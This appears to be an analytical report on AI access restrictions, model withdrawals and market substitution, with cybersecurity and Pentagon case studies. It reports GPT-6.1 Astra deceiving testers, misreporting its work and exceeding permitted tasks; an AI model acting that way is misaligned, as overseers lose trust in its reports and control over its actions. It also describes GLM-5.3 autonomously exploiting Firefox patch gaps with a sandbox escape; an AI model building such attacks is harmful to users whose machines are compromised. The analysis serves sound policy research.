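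Repair seems to have depended more on who owned the code than on which model found the flaw. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model, to fix more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. They were repairing their own code, so they did not have to wait for a volunteer to read a report. The count includes flaws of every severity, so it can't be compared directly with the 75.

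### Attacks built from published fixes

Repairing a flaw can briefly make it easier to attack. Mozilla publishes security fixes in Firefox's source code before users receive the update that contains them. It describes the fixes as ordinary improvements, but anyone who recognises one as a security fix learns where the flaw is. Ament and colleagues call the delay before the update reaches users the "patch gap", and tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit it.

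According to *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026), the researchers gave GLM-5.3 a version of Firefox, a few simple tools and public information that included later changes to the code. They told it to look for fixes that users did not yet have, and left it to choose the flaws and plan the attack. The goal was a web page that would copy a file from a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded.

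GLM-5.3 successfully attacked all six versions of Firefox that were current between 17 September and 26 October 2026, for about $1,000 each. According to a Russian news report, *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), each attack took 12 to 48 hours, and a similar attempt on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of spending.

The six successes were not independent, because GLM-5.3 used the same previously unpublished flaw each time to escape the browser's isolation, which separates web pages from the rest of the computer. Mozilla fixed the flaw in Firefox 159 on 27 October, after Epoch's researchers reported it. Without that flaw, the model would have needed another way out, and the experiment does not show how often it would have found one.

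In spring, Mozilla used Mythos Preview to fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, yet a weaker model found a serious one in autumn. The spring search may have missed it, or programmers may have introduced it later. Software changes every month, so a single head start can't protect it for long.

A company that finds ten times as many flaws also publishes many more fixes, and each fix gives attackers a clue to a flaw they can exploit until users install the update. The months before GLM-5.3 would have helped most if software companies had used them to shorten the time between publishing a fix and users installing it. Mozilla's practice in September and October still left enough time for a model that needed at most two days to exploit such a clue.

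### October 2026 and the search for harm

In late October so many serious vulnerabilities became public that people began calling the month "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, names a flaw called PHP2Shell and others in GitLab, a platform for storing and managing code. He also cites reports that emergency security teams were overworked and that the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals while hackers were suspected of stealing billions.

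Lambert does not attribute any of this to a specific open-weight model. A wave of disclosures is weak evidence of attacks because defenders also disclose flaws, usually once a repair is ready. Months of searching for flaws with Mythos Preview and other models would produce one even if no criminal had used AI. Thefts are better evidence of harm, but Lambert notes that cryptocurrency companies suffered large thefts long before these models existed.

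If GLM-5.3 had caused an attack, investigators would have trouble tracing it to the model. Anthropic can search its own records for misuse of Claude, and Axios mentions a Chinese spying campaign that used Anthropic's models against 30 organisations. Nobody keeps such records for a model on a private machine, and an exploit may not show which model wrote it. *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's page for the model, lists about 410,000 downloads in a month, but that figure includes repeat downloads and doesn't show how people used the files.

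Two months after an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview became available, nobody had publicly traced any harm to it. This is evidence against predictions of immediate catastrophe, but much weaker evidence about whether attacks became somewhat more common, since investigators could easily have missed a moderate increase.

### The April warnings and Lambert's reply

Several commentators had predicted severe damage if such a model spread, and Lambert collected some of their statements. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, said that Mythos Preview in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster". Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, expected chaos as attackers learned of previously unknown flaws in almost all software. Chmura (2026), in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, predicted more specifically that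 over the following months attackers would exploit more flaws that were known but unrepaired.

Lambert's argument in April rested partly on cost. He guessed that a model like Mythos Preview might have eight trillion parameters and need about 100 data-centre chips, at roughly $10,000 a day, so he thought few attackers could run one. His estimates, which he called rough, proved far too high for GLM-5.3. It has 753 billion parameters, less than a tenth of his guess, and its Firefox attacks cost about $1,000 each.

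A few weeks before the October disclosures, he went further and wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April. He expected more security incidents, but thought they would only speed up an existing trend. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had been freely available for over a month and little had visibly changed.

This reasoning is flawed because GLM-5.3 arrived in late August. By then defenders had been working for almost five months, Mozilla had made its 271 repairs, and companies had begun to ship security updates faster. One would expect a calm September if the April warnings were exaggerated, but also if they were correct and the delay had worked. GLM-5.3 was also probably somewhat weaker than Mythos Preview, which makes the comparison even less informative.

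Sceptics noted that OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general sale in April without a catastrophe. That doesn't settle the question either, because OpenAI could filter requests and close accounts, which nobody can do with leaked weights.

On 30 October, Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his view but was nervous about it. He doubted that "fine" was the right word for a long and expensive change in how companies maintain software, and gave more credit to people who had predicted a period of instability. He also pointed out that in the Firefox experiment's scenario, an attacker with an exploit still needs someone to set up the page, bring victims to it and use what it steals. A model that makes one step easier increases harm only as far as the other steps allow.

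A writer at Lawfare, a US website about law and national security, calls the attempt to keep such models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to concentrate on securing their systems. That conclusion makes sense over a period of years, because many suppliers will match any given model in that time. Anthropic claimed only that a temporary restriction would allow time for the same repairs the writer recommends.

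### Defenders outside the programme

The restriction also kept Mythos Preview from people who would have used it to protect themselves. Anthropic later extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, but that still left out nearly every hospital, town council and small software company. Some of them benefited indirectly because they run software that Anthropic or its partners had scanned, though those scans couldn't find mistakes in code the organisations had written for themselves.

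Z.ai used this gap to promote GLM-5.3. It argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced tools too, and promised to audit selected projects and give them access to the model. This was marketing, but the need for such tools was real. Hugging Face was outside OpenAI's programme when it was attacked in July, and finished its investigation with one of Z.ai's earlier models. Lambert had raised a related concern in April that a single private company should not determine the security of infrastructure the whole world relies on.

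Both American developers loosened their restrictions. Anthropic started a programme that lifts some safeguards for verified security professionals, though on its less capable models. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that OpenAI made its own security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more permissive in June. It also notes that researchers could already find many of the flaws without Mythos, which suggests that lack of access hindered them less in finding flaws than in proving which ones were dangerous.

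Identity checks can't ensure that every legitimate defender gets access. Anthropic describes security as an especially hard field for safeguards because the same capability can serve harmless and harmful ends. A volunteer who maintains a small program may have no employer to vouch for them, and a team under attack doesn't have time to fill out a verification form. Nobody has published a count of the defenders who asked for Mythos Preview and didn't get it, or of the attacks they might have stopped with it.

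### What would have happened otherwise

The 143 days between the two events measure Anthropic's influence only if users would otherwise have had an unrestricted Mythos Preview on 7 April, which is doubtful. Graham told Axios that Anthropic had never formally planned to sell this version to the general public. The preview also cost five times as much as Claude Opus, by Lambert's account, so many customers might not have bought it.

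More plausibly, Anthropic would have sold the model with safeguards in April instead of June. Ordinary customers would then have had something like Fable 5 up to 63 days earlier. Attackers would have gained only what they could get past the filters, and defenders would have lost part of their exclusive use of the model. The size of both effects depends on how well filters built in April would have worked, and in May Anthropic thought nobody's filters were good enough.

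OpenAI's decisions mattered as much as Anthropic's. If OpenAI had released its comparable model without restrictions in April, Anthropic's restrictions would have delayed users' access to the capability by a few weeks at most. The delay was longer only because both companies restricted access. OpenAI was already preparing its restricted release when Anthropic made its announcement, so it may have decided independently, though the two companies could have influenced each other earlier.

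Researchers could test whether the head start reduced attacks by comparing the programs Glasswing covered with a similar group it didn't cover. Suppose, with invented figures, that attackers exploited 10 flaws a month in each group before GLM-5.3's release, then 12 in the covered group and 18 in the other afterward. The difference of 6 a month would be an estimate of what the early search prevented. But Anthropic chose the most important software, which attackers also prefer, so researchers would have to match the two groups carefully.

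Even a good comparison of this kind would measure only the value of giving defenders the model. To measure the added value of also withholding it from everyone else, researchers would need a similarly capable model that defenders and the public received on the same day. GPT-5.5 comes closest, but it was weaker at building exploits and had its own safeguards.

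## Case reports: AI models refused, suspended or withheld

Anthropic decided who could use Mythos Preview, but customers also lose models through disputes and government orders. In 2026 the US Defense Department dropped Claude after Anthropic refused to permit two military uses, and replaced it in about seven months. That same year, Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 for about 18 days because of a government order, and OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The last two cases are weaker evidence about whether customers can substitute other models, because usage data don't show where Fable 5's customers went and reports describe GPT-6.1 Astra's improvements only in general terms.

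### Anthropic's refusal to the Defense Department

Anthropic says it put Claude on the US government's classified networks in June 2024, before any other leading AI developer did. The Department of Defense came to depend on it. Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for the department's technology, said it had been a mistake to rely on one model (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). OpenAI had comparable models, but says it stayed out of classified work at first because its safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic was therefore a pivotal supplier on those networks partly because of OpenAI's own safety choice.

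In February 2026 the department wanted Anthropic to let it use Claude "for all lawful purposes". Anthropic asked for two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department said it planned neither, but it would not let a supplier restrict lawful uses. Michigan Public's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026) reports that the department set a deadline of 5:01 p.m. on 27 February and threatened to end a contract worth up to $200 million. The department also threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law.

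Anthropic did not change its position. President Trump gave the military six months to phase out Claude, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, which can keep a company's products out of military contracts. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reports that, hours later, OpenAI announced an agreement to provide models for classified networks.

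Anthropic had withheld only two uses. The department chose to give up all the others, so most of what it lost did not result directly from Anthropic's safety choice.

### Did OpenAI accept what Anthropic refused?

Before its deal with the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, OpenAI said it shared Anthropic's limits. It published parts of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026).

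| Issue | What Anthropic asked for | What OpenAI's contract provides |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | All lawful uses except two | All lawful purposes |
| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons | The model may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control |
| Domestic surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including with data the government buys |
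| Intelligence agencies | Not one of the disputed points | Agencies such as the NSA need a separate agreement |

The two companies differ most on weapons. OpenAI's clause restricts use only where a law, regulation or department policy requires human control, while Anthropic's exception would have applied even without such a requirement. OpenAI says later changes in the law won't loosen its limits, because the contract refers to the rules as they stand today. In the published extract, however, only the directive on weapons testing has a date of issue.

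OpenAI also relies on technical limits. It runs the models on cloud servers with filters that it controls, involves its own security-cleared staff, and does not install models on drones or other devices. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device. This argument is persuasive for a weapon that must work without a network connection, but less so for one that can stay connected to a server.

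The department accepted much of what it had refused Anthropic on surveillance when it dealt with OpenAI. Critics cited by Axios argued that OpenAI's agreement could still allow surveillance of Americans. On 2 March, three days after Anthropic's deadline, OpenAI and the department added the explicit ban shown in the table. Anthropic's refusal may have made the ban easier to obtain by drawing attention to the issue, though the criticism of OpenAI could have been enough.

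The department's access was therefore still restricted, but it obtained wider written permission on weapons than Anthropic had offered. The department said it planned neither of the disputed uses, so the agreement is not evidence that OpenAI's models were later used for them. It mainly won acceptance of the principle that the law, rather than a supplier's policy, sets the limits.

By November the dispute covered more than the two original uses. Michael told CNBC that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports that rules Anthropic announced on 8 October bar customers from using Claude to build software for targeting or fire control, or to weaponise drones. OpenAI's published clauses do not ban such work as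 long as a person keeps the control that the law requires, so the department could probably use OpenAI's models for work that Anthropic refused.

The Pentagon also has suppliers that impose fewer controls. Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* reports that it now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. The Pentagon can run an open-weight model on its own machines, where the developer has no filters or staff. If such a model is good enough for a task, the cloud-only terms in OpenAI's contract don't stop the Pentagon from using it for that task.

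### Seven months to replace Claude

OpenAI agreed to supply the department within a day, but moving the work took much longer. In June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September, 195 days after Anthropic's deadline, Michael said about 90% of the work had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month.

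Accounts of the last stage conflict. Michael said the work on Maven, the platform that the software company Palantir runs to organise the military's intelligence, had moved "months ago". But several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the department was still using Claude for intelligence and for operations against Iran a week before it announced it had stopped. They described Claude as embedded in Maven. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, which carries the BBC's report, also quotes Lauren Kahn, a former defence official at Georgetown University, as saying the delay shows such systems are "not just plug and play".

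The department always had a leading model to work with, because it kept using Claude while it prepared the replacements. Anthropic had said it did not want to deprive soldiers of important tools in the middle of a war. If Anthropic had cut off access on 27 February, the day before the US and Israel attacked Iran, the department would have had a contract with OpenAI but few working systems built on OpenAI's models. We can therefore learn from this case how long a large organisation takes to switch models, but little about how it would cope with losing one suddenly.

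It is also unclear how good the replacements are. Michael said soldiers using Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, reports that Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said the change had no operational impact. Both men have an interest in a successful switch, since Michael defends the decision and Palantir promotes a platform that lets customers change models.

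One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the department's platform, which did not allow users to build agents or connect a model to their email, so the comparison is weak evidence about the models themselves.

Contractors that already used several suppliers had less to do. Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" because no part of its work depended on any single company's language model, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Michael concluded that the department should also avoid depending on one supplier, and it now plans to keep several models in use.

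### The lawsuits

The department had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both designations. On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down one as unlawful retaliation for the company's public statements. Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, explains that the ruling still left the department free to stop buying Claude and choose another supplier.

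On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one. The law behind the designation does not require a supplier to have hostile intent. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the court relied on Claude's refusals to answer questions from one agency's researchers and on Anthropic's objection that a possible military operation would break its terms. Anthropic later resolved the refusals, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

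On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The court had not decided by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

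Neither ruling changes the department's ability to find another supplier, but they matter more to developers deciding whether to refuse its terms. If the September ruling stands, a developer that refuses risks losing sales to defence contractors as well as its own contract. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* notes that contractors need to remove Anthropic's products only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing, which limits that loss. Refusing can also attract customers. Claude rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after the dispute, though downloads don't show how many people kept using it or switched from another chatbot.

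The department still regards Anthropic as a risk. On 20 November, Michael was asked whether the department used Claude at all. He ruled out using it for war activities, supply chain work and the tasks Anthropic refuses. He did not rule out other uses, even though the department had earlier told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

### The suspension of Fable 5

The US government's decision, not Anthropic's, removed Claude Fable 5 from the market. On 12 June, three days after the model went on sale, the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic said in a statement quoted by the blogger Willison (2026) that the government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern.

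Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone because the order took effect at once and the company could not reliably tell which customers were foreign nationals. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not require it to cut off Americans. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) links the order to a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day.

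The suspension was therefore not a safety choice by Anthropic, but it can still show what customers do when a leading model disappears without warning. Rival developers could not build a new model in response within 18 days, so customers could choose only among models that already existed or were about to be released.

Customers had several alternatives during the suspension. Anthropic's other models stayed available, including Claude Opus 4.8, which already handled the requests that Fable 5's safeguards blocked. OpenAI had been selling GPT-5.5 since April, and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 around the time of the suspension. Customers could switch to Opus 4.8 without opening a new account, which may have kept many of them with Anthropic. A dispute that removed all of a developer's models would have forced them to look elsewhere.

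The closest thing to a measurement is Vercel's finding that nine in ten of the teams using Fable 5 in July were new to it. The share of earlier users who left cannot be calculated from this figure alone, because it also depends on how many teams used the model each month. If 100 teams used it in June and 300 in July, 30 of the July teams were returning and 70 of the original 100 had stayed away. If 1,000 used it in July, all 100 could have returned. New users would also have outnumbered old ones without any suspension, because the June group had only about three days to try the model and the July group had a month.

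Vercel's data also don't show a clear move to rivals. Open-weight developers' share of tokens rose sharply between April and June, and Fable 5 was unavailable for more than half of June. But their share rose again in July, after Fable 5 had returned. If the suspension had been the main cause, the share should have levelled off or fallen in July, unless many customers stayed with their new suppliers. Low prices are a simpler explanation for both increases.

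The model that returned was also more limited. RANE's *Anthropic to restore access to Fable 5 AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic said Fable 5 would hand some routine work, including coding and debugging, to Opus 4.8. A programmer who stayed away in July may have wanted to avoid these handovers, worried about another suspension, or found something better in June. To separate these reasons, researchers would need to follow individual customers from 11 June onwards and record which model handled each kind of task.

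### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model deceived people more often in tests than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking with the user. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

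This was a safety choice and it affected every potential user, but OpenAI was mainly protecting customers from the model's own behaviour rather than the public from malicious customers. A business that lets a model work unsupervised doesn't want false reports about what the model did. OpenAI might have held the model back for commercial reasons alone, so the decision is weak evidence of what a developer does when safety and customers' wishes conflict.

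Users still had several other OpenAI models to choose from. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, the company had started releasing GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before the cancellation. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, as Reuters reported that day. Users could also choose Moonshot's Kimi K3, or download Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and run it themselves.

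Users missed an improvement on GPT-6 Astra. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* lists better writing, more ability to handle complex jobs alone and less "model laziness". Those descriptions are too general to identify an equivalent from a rival, and without published scores for GPT-6.1 Astra, nobody can calculate how long rivals took to catch up. A competitor may have offered the same improvements before October or may have needed another six months.

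OpenAI hopes to reuse the underlying model in future versions of GPT-6. If it can correct the behaviour, users may eventually get most of the improvements under another name, and the decision will only have delayed them. To measure that delay, a researcher would have to check when a model of similar ability went on sale, even if it wasn't called GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Comparing the three cases

| | Claude at the Defense Department | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-6.1 Astra |
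|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Anthropic refused two uses, then the department dropped Claude | The US government, with Anthropic extending the cut-off to all customers | OpenAI |
| Who went without | The department, and contractors it told to remove Claude | Every customer, for about 18 days | Every potential user, from October |
| Alternatives | OpenAI, Google, xAI and open-weight models | Anthropic's other models and rivals' models | OpenAI's other GPT-6 models and rivals' models |
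| Speed of replacement | An agreement within a day, and 90% of the work moved in 195 days | Weaker models available immediately | Existing models available immediately, with no date for an equivalent |
| What users lost | Months of effort, and possibly some quality | Anthropic's best public model for 18 days, and some coding help afterwards | Improvements that reports don't quantify |

Other models were available in all three cases, but that alone does not show that all three refusals were ineffective. The Defense Department could replace its supplier only if another company accepted its terms. It had a large budget and could threaten a developer that refused, so it probably found a willing supplier faster than an ordinary buyer would have. Security rules and years of integration then slowed the switch, whereas a small company with a simple application could have switched in days.

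Fable 5's suspension was a better test of whether customers stay with a supplier out of habit. Customers could wait, use an older model or switch to a rival, and their choices would show how much they valued the best model over a familiar supplier. But an 18-day suspension would understate switching after a permanent withdrawal, because customers who expect a model to return have little reason to rebuild their software around another.

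Nobody had built a business on GPT-6.1 Astra, so we can't learn from its cancellation whether users leave a supplier. The cancellation instead affects the improvements that become available to users each month, and how much it matters depends on whether competitors were close to the same improvements.

### Refusals that never become public

Reported cases are a biased sample of refusals, and they tend to make refusals look less effective than they are. When a second supplier takes the work, it may announce a contract, and the first may complain or sue. When no other supplier does, the customer often abandons the project, and journalists have no new contract to write about.

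An example with invented numbers shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose developers refuse 100 customers in a year, and another supplier serves 40 of them while 60 go without. If journalists report 30% of the cases in which another supplier served the customer and 5% of the cases in which none did, readers learn of 12 of the former and 3 of the latter. Rivals then appear to have served 80% of the refused customers, when they actually served 40%.

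Claude's refusals to answer an agency's researchers became public as evidence in a Washington lawsuit against the government, and might otherwise have stayed private. Other agencies and companies must have received similar refusals, but without a dispute they had no reason to publish what they did next.

Cancelled models are even harder to count. GPT-6.1 Astra had a planned release date, and OpenAI discussed the cancellation with a newspaper, but a developer that abandons a dangerous capability early in training may never mention it. If no competitor develops the capability either, outsiders have no product to compare, even though this would be the clearest case of a developer keeping something out of users' reach.

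Omissions could also bias news reports in the other direction, by understating how often users get around a refusal. A person whose chatbot refuses a question and who gets the answer from another one a minute later doesn't make the news, though these easy substitutions are probably far more common than disputes with governments. The direction of the overall bias depends on which refusals a researcher counts, and it may differ between large contracts and everyday questions.

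To reduce the bias, researchers would have to start with a list of refusals, rather than famous cases, and then find out what happened. Developers could supply such a list by recording the customers they turn away and the models they cancel for safety reasons. The Defense Department could list every use it asked suppliers to permit in a given year. A researcher could then draw a random sample and check six months later which customers had found another supplier and how well the replacement worked.

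## Natural experiments: markets in which one supplier withdrew

Natural experiments can supply the comparison that case reports and usage records lack. In a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control cuts off some people but not other, similar people, so the second group shows roughly what would have happened to the first without the cutoff. The closest example for AI is Italy's four-week block of ChatGPT in 2023. Three cases from other markets provide more evidence about where customers go: a pharmacy chain that stopped selling cigarettes, a drug company that made its painkiller harder to abuse, and websites that had to check visitors' ages.

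### Difference-in-differences

The usual method for analysing such events, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the unaffected group from the change in the affected group. Suppose an AI developer leaves one region and stays in another. The figures below are invented and are in thousands of requests a week.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region it left: the developer's own requests | 40 | 0 | −40 |
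| Region it left: rivals' requests | 60 | 90 | +30 |
| Region where it stayed: the developer's own requests | 40 | 44 | +4 |
| Region where it stayed: rivals' requests | 60 | 66 | +6 |

Rivals replaced 55% of the use lost through the withdrawal. The whole market was growing, and without the withdrawal the developer would have gained 4 thousand requests a week and its rivals 6 thousand, as they did in the other region. Instead, the developer lost 40 thousand in the first region and its rivals gained 30 thousand. The withdrawal therefore reduced the developer's use by 44 thousand requests a week and increased its rivals' use by 24 thousand, while the remaining 20 thousand disappeared. The first region's figures alone would suggest that rivals replaced 75%, because they don't account for market growth.

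The calculation assumes that the two regions would have changed in the same way if the developer had stayed in both. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether the regions followed parallel trends before the withdrawal. They can also run a placebo test, which repeats the calculation for a date when nothing happened and should find no effect. The withdrawal must also have no effect on the region where the developer stayed. If rivals ran short of computing power because of their new customers, service could get worse in both regions and the comparison would be misleading.

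### Italy's block of ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. OpenAI cut off users in Italy and restored access on 28 April. The block was a regulator's decision rather than a safety choice by OpenAI, but it removed the leading chatbot from one country almost immediately.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared more than 8,000 programmers on GitHub in Italy, Austria and France. In the first two working days after OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy, the chance that an Italian programmer with a listed employer or organisation published a finished version of a program fell by about half, then recovered. Other measures of output, such as the amount of code submitted, showed no significant change.

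The same economists, Kreitmeir and Raschky, replaced that result with a larger analysis, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). They followed more than 36,000 programmers, added Spain to the comparison group, and compared four working days before the block with four after it. They found no significant overall effect on output, although Italians became less likely to close items on their projects' lists of bugs and tasks. Less experienced programmers became slightly more productive, perhaps because they no longer spent time on ChatGPT's mistakes.

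*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It studied 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal over 16 weeks and found that the block reduced Italians' output by 6.4%, and by 15.2% among the least experienced quarter. The longer window is better suited to software projects, which take weeks, but it doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because the study also found that output fell by about 8% in the first week. The two teams also chose different comparison countries and defined inexperience differently.

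The studies also disagree about what else Italians could use. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard were still accessible. Bonabi and colleagues say that Bard launched in Europe later, in July 2023, and Claude in May 2024, and conclude that no rival general-purpose chatbot was available. GitHub Copilot, which completes code as a programmer types, remained available, but it ran on OpenAI's technology.

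Bonabi and colleagues tested whether programmers had switched to Copilot. If they had, the block should have reduced output less in programming languages that Copilot fully supported. Output fell by 5.2% in those languages and by 8.5% in languages it did not support. The researchers consider these results similar and see no evidence of switching. Taken at face value, the gap would mean that Copilot made up for about two fifths of the loss, but the margin of error also includes no switching.

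Many Italians tried to regain access to ChatGPT itself. On the first working day of the block, searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on Google's 100-point scale of relative interest. The average increase over the week was 21 points. Use of Tor bridges, hidden entry points to a network that conceals a user's location, rose by about 9%. Kreitmeir and Raschky note that many employers forbid such tools on work devices. A VPN can get around a block in one country, but it doesn't help when a developer withdraws a model everywhere.

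These results don't show how much of the lost ChatGPT use moved to other products, because the data cover programmers' output rather than their use of AI. Fewer substitutes were also available at the time of the block than are today. An Italian programmer who lost one chatbot in 2026 could use several others or download an open-weight model, so the loss of output would probably be smaller.

Later research has focused on other questions. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) examines how users of AI companions react psychologically when a company withdraws or changes one, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. When SpicyChat's iPhone app stopped working after its removal from Apple's store, users complained about the inconvenience but could reach the same companions on the web. Usage figures from the suspension of Claude Fable 5 don't show where its customers went.

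### CVS stops selling tobacco

On 3 September 2014, the American pharmacy chain CVS stopped selling tobacco in its more than 7,800 stores. In *Impact of CVS Pharmacy's Discontinuance of Tobacco Sales on Cigarette Purchasing (2012–2014)*, Polinski, Howell and colleagues (2017) examined whether this affected total cigarette purchases. All of the researchers worked for CVS, which had an interest in a positive result.

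The first analysis used a panel of households that scanned everything they bought. Of the 8,952 that had bought cigarettes in the previous three months, 185 had bought them only at CVS, 453 at CVS and elsewhere, and 8,314 only elsewhere. Over the following year, the CVS-only households were 38% more likely (confidence interval 6% to 81%) to stop buying cigarettes for at least six months than the households that had never bought them there. Households that had bought cigarettes both at CVS and elsewhere were no more likely to stop than those that had never bought them at CVS.

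Most CVS-only households were light buyers, and 69% had bought cigarettes in only one of the three months. But the effect was larger among those that had bought at least three packs, which were 2.3 times as likely to stop as comparable households that shopped elsewhere. CVS also ran a prominent campaign to help people quit smoking, so some households may have stopped because of the campaign rather than because CVS no longer sold cigarettes.

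The researchers then compared 13 states where CVS had at least 15% of the retail market with three states where it had no stores. Over eight months, smokers in the 13 states bought about five fewer packs each, or 95 million in total. Retail Dive reported that some experts found CVS's evidence inconclusive because smoking was already declining. The comparison between states allows for a national decline, but three western states are a small control group.

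Multiplying each group's published average purchases by its size shows that CVS had sold about 9,200 of the panel's 270,000 packs, or 3.4%. Polinski and colleagues put the fall in total sales at 1%. If both figures are right, other shops replaced roughly 71% of CVS's sales.

The 1% may be too low, however. Five packs are about 2% of what a pack-a-day smoker buys in eight months, and if purchases fell by 2%, other shops replaced only 41% of the lost sales. But CVS probably sold more than 3.4% of the cigarettes in the 13 states, because it had more stores there, and a larger share would raise both estimates. If its share was 5%, other shops replaced 80% of the lost sales with a 1% fall and 60% with a 2% fall. They therefore probably replaced between two fifths and four fifths of the lost sales.

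Those customers didn't move to a more harmful product, since petrol stations sell the same cigarettes as pharmacies. Dropping tobacco also cost CVS more than its cigarette sales. INFORMS's *Banning Unhealthy Products in Plea for Public Health Has Financial Downfalls* (2021) reports research finding that retailers that do this may lose up to 4% of their gross sales, because tobacco brings people into the shop. An AI developer that refuses one kind of request could similarly lose a customer's other work.

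### OxyContin and heroin

OxyContin is a prescription opioid that releases its active ingredient, oxycodone, over 12 hours. People who misused it crushed the pills to get the whole dose at once. In August 2010 its maker, Purdue Pharma, replaced the pills with a version that turned gummy when crushed. The change resembles a refusal built into an AI model more than a supplier leaving the market, because patients could still take the drug as directed and its price did not change.

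*How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2018) uses statistical tests to find the month in which each of several national trends changed direction. Oxycodone consumption stopped rising in August 2010, and heroin deaths began to climb in September. None of the seven other opioids that the US drug agency tracked showed a similar downward turn, so a general crackdown on opioids is an unlikely explanation.

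The new pills reached the whole country at once, so no state could serve as an unaffected comparison. The economists instead sorted states into four groups, by whether they had been above or below the median in oxycodone consumption before 2010 and in heroin deaths, a sign of how easy heroin was to get. Heroin deaths rose in all four groups, but most in the states above the median on both measures.

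Deaths from opioids other than heroin had been rising quickly, then levelled off, reflecting the fall at the original supplier. Total deaths did not fall. Evans and colleagues conclude that a heroin death replaced each death from other opioids that the new pills prevented, so about 100% of the fall was replaced, measured in deaths.

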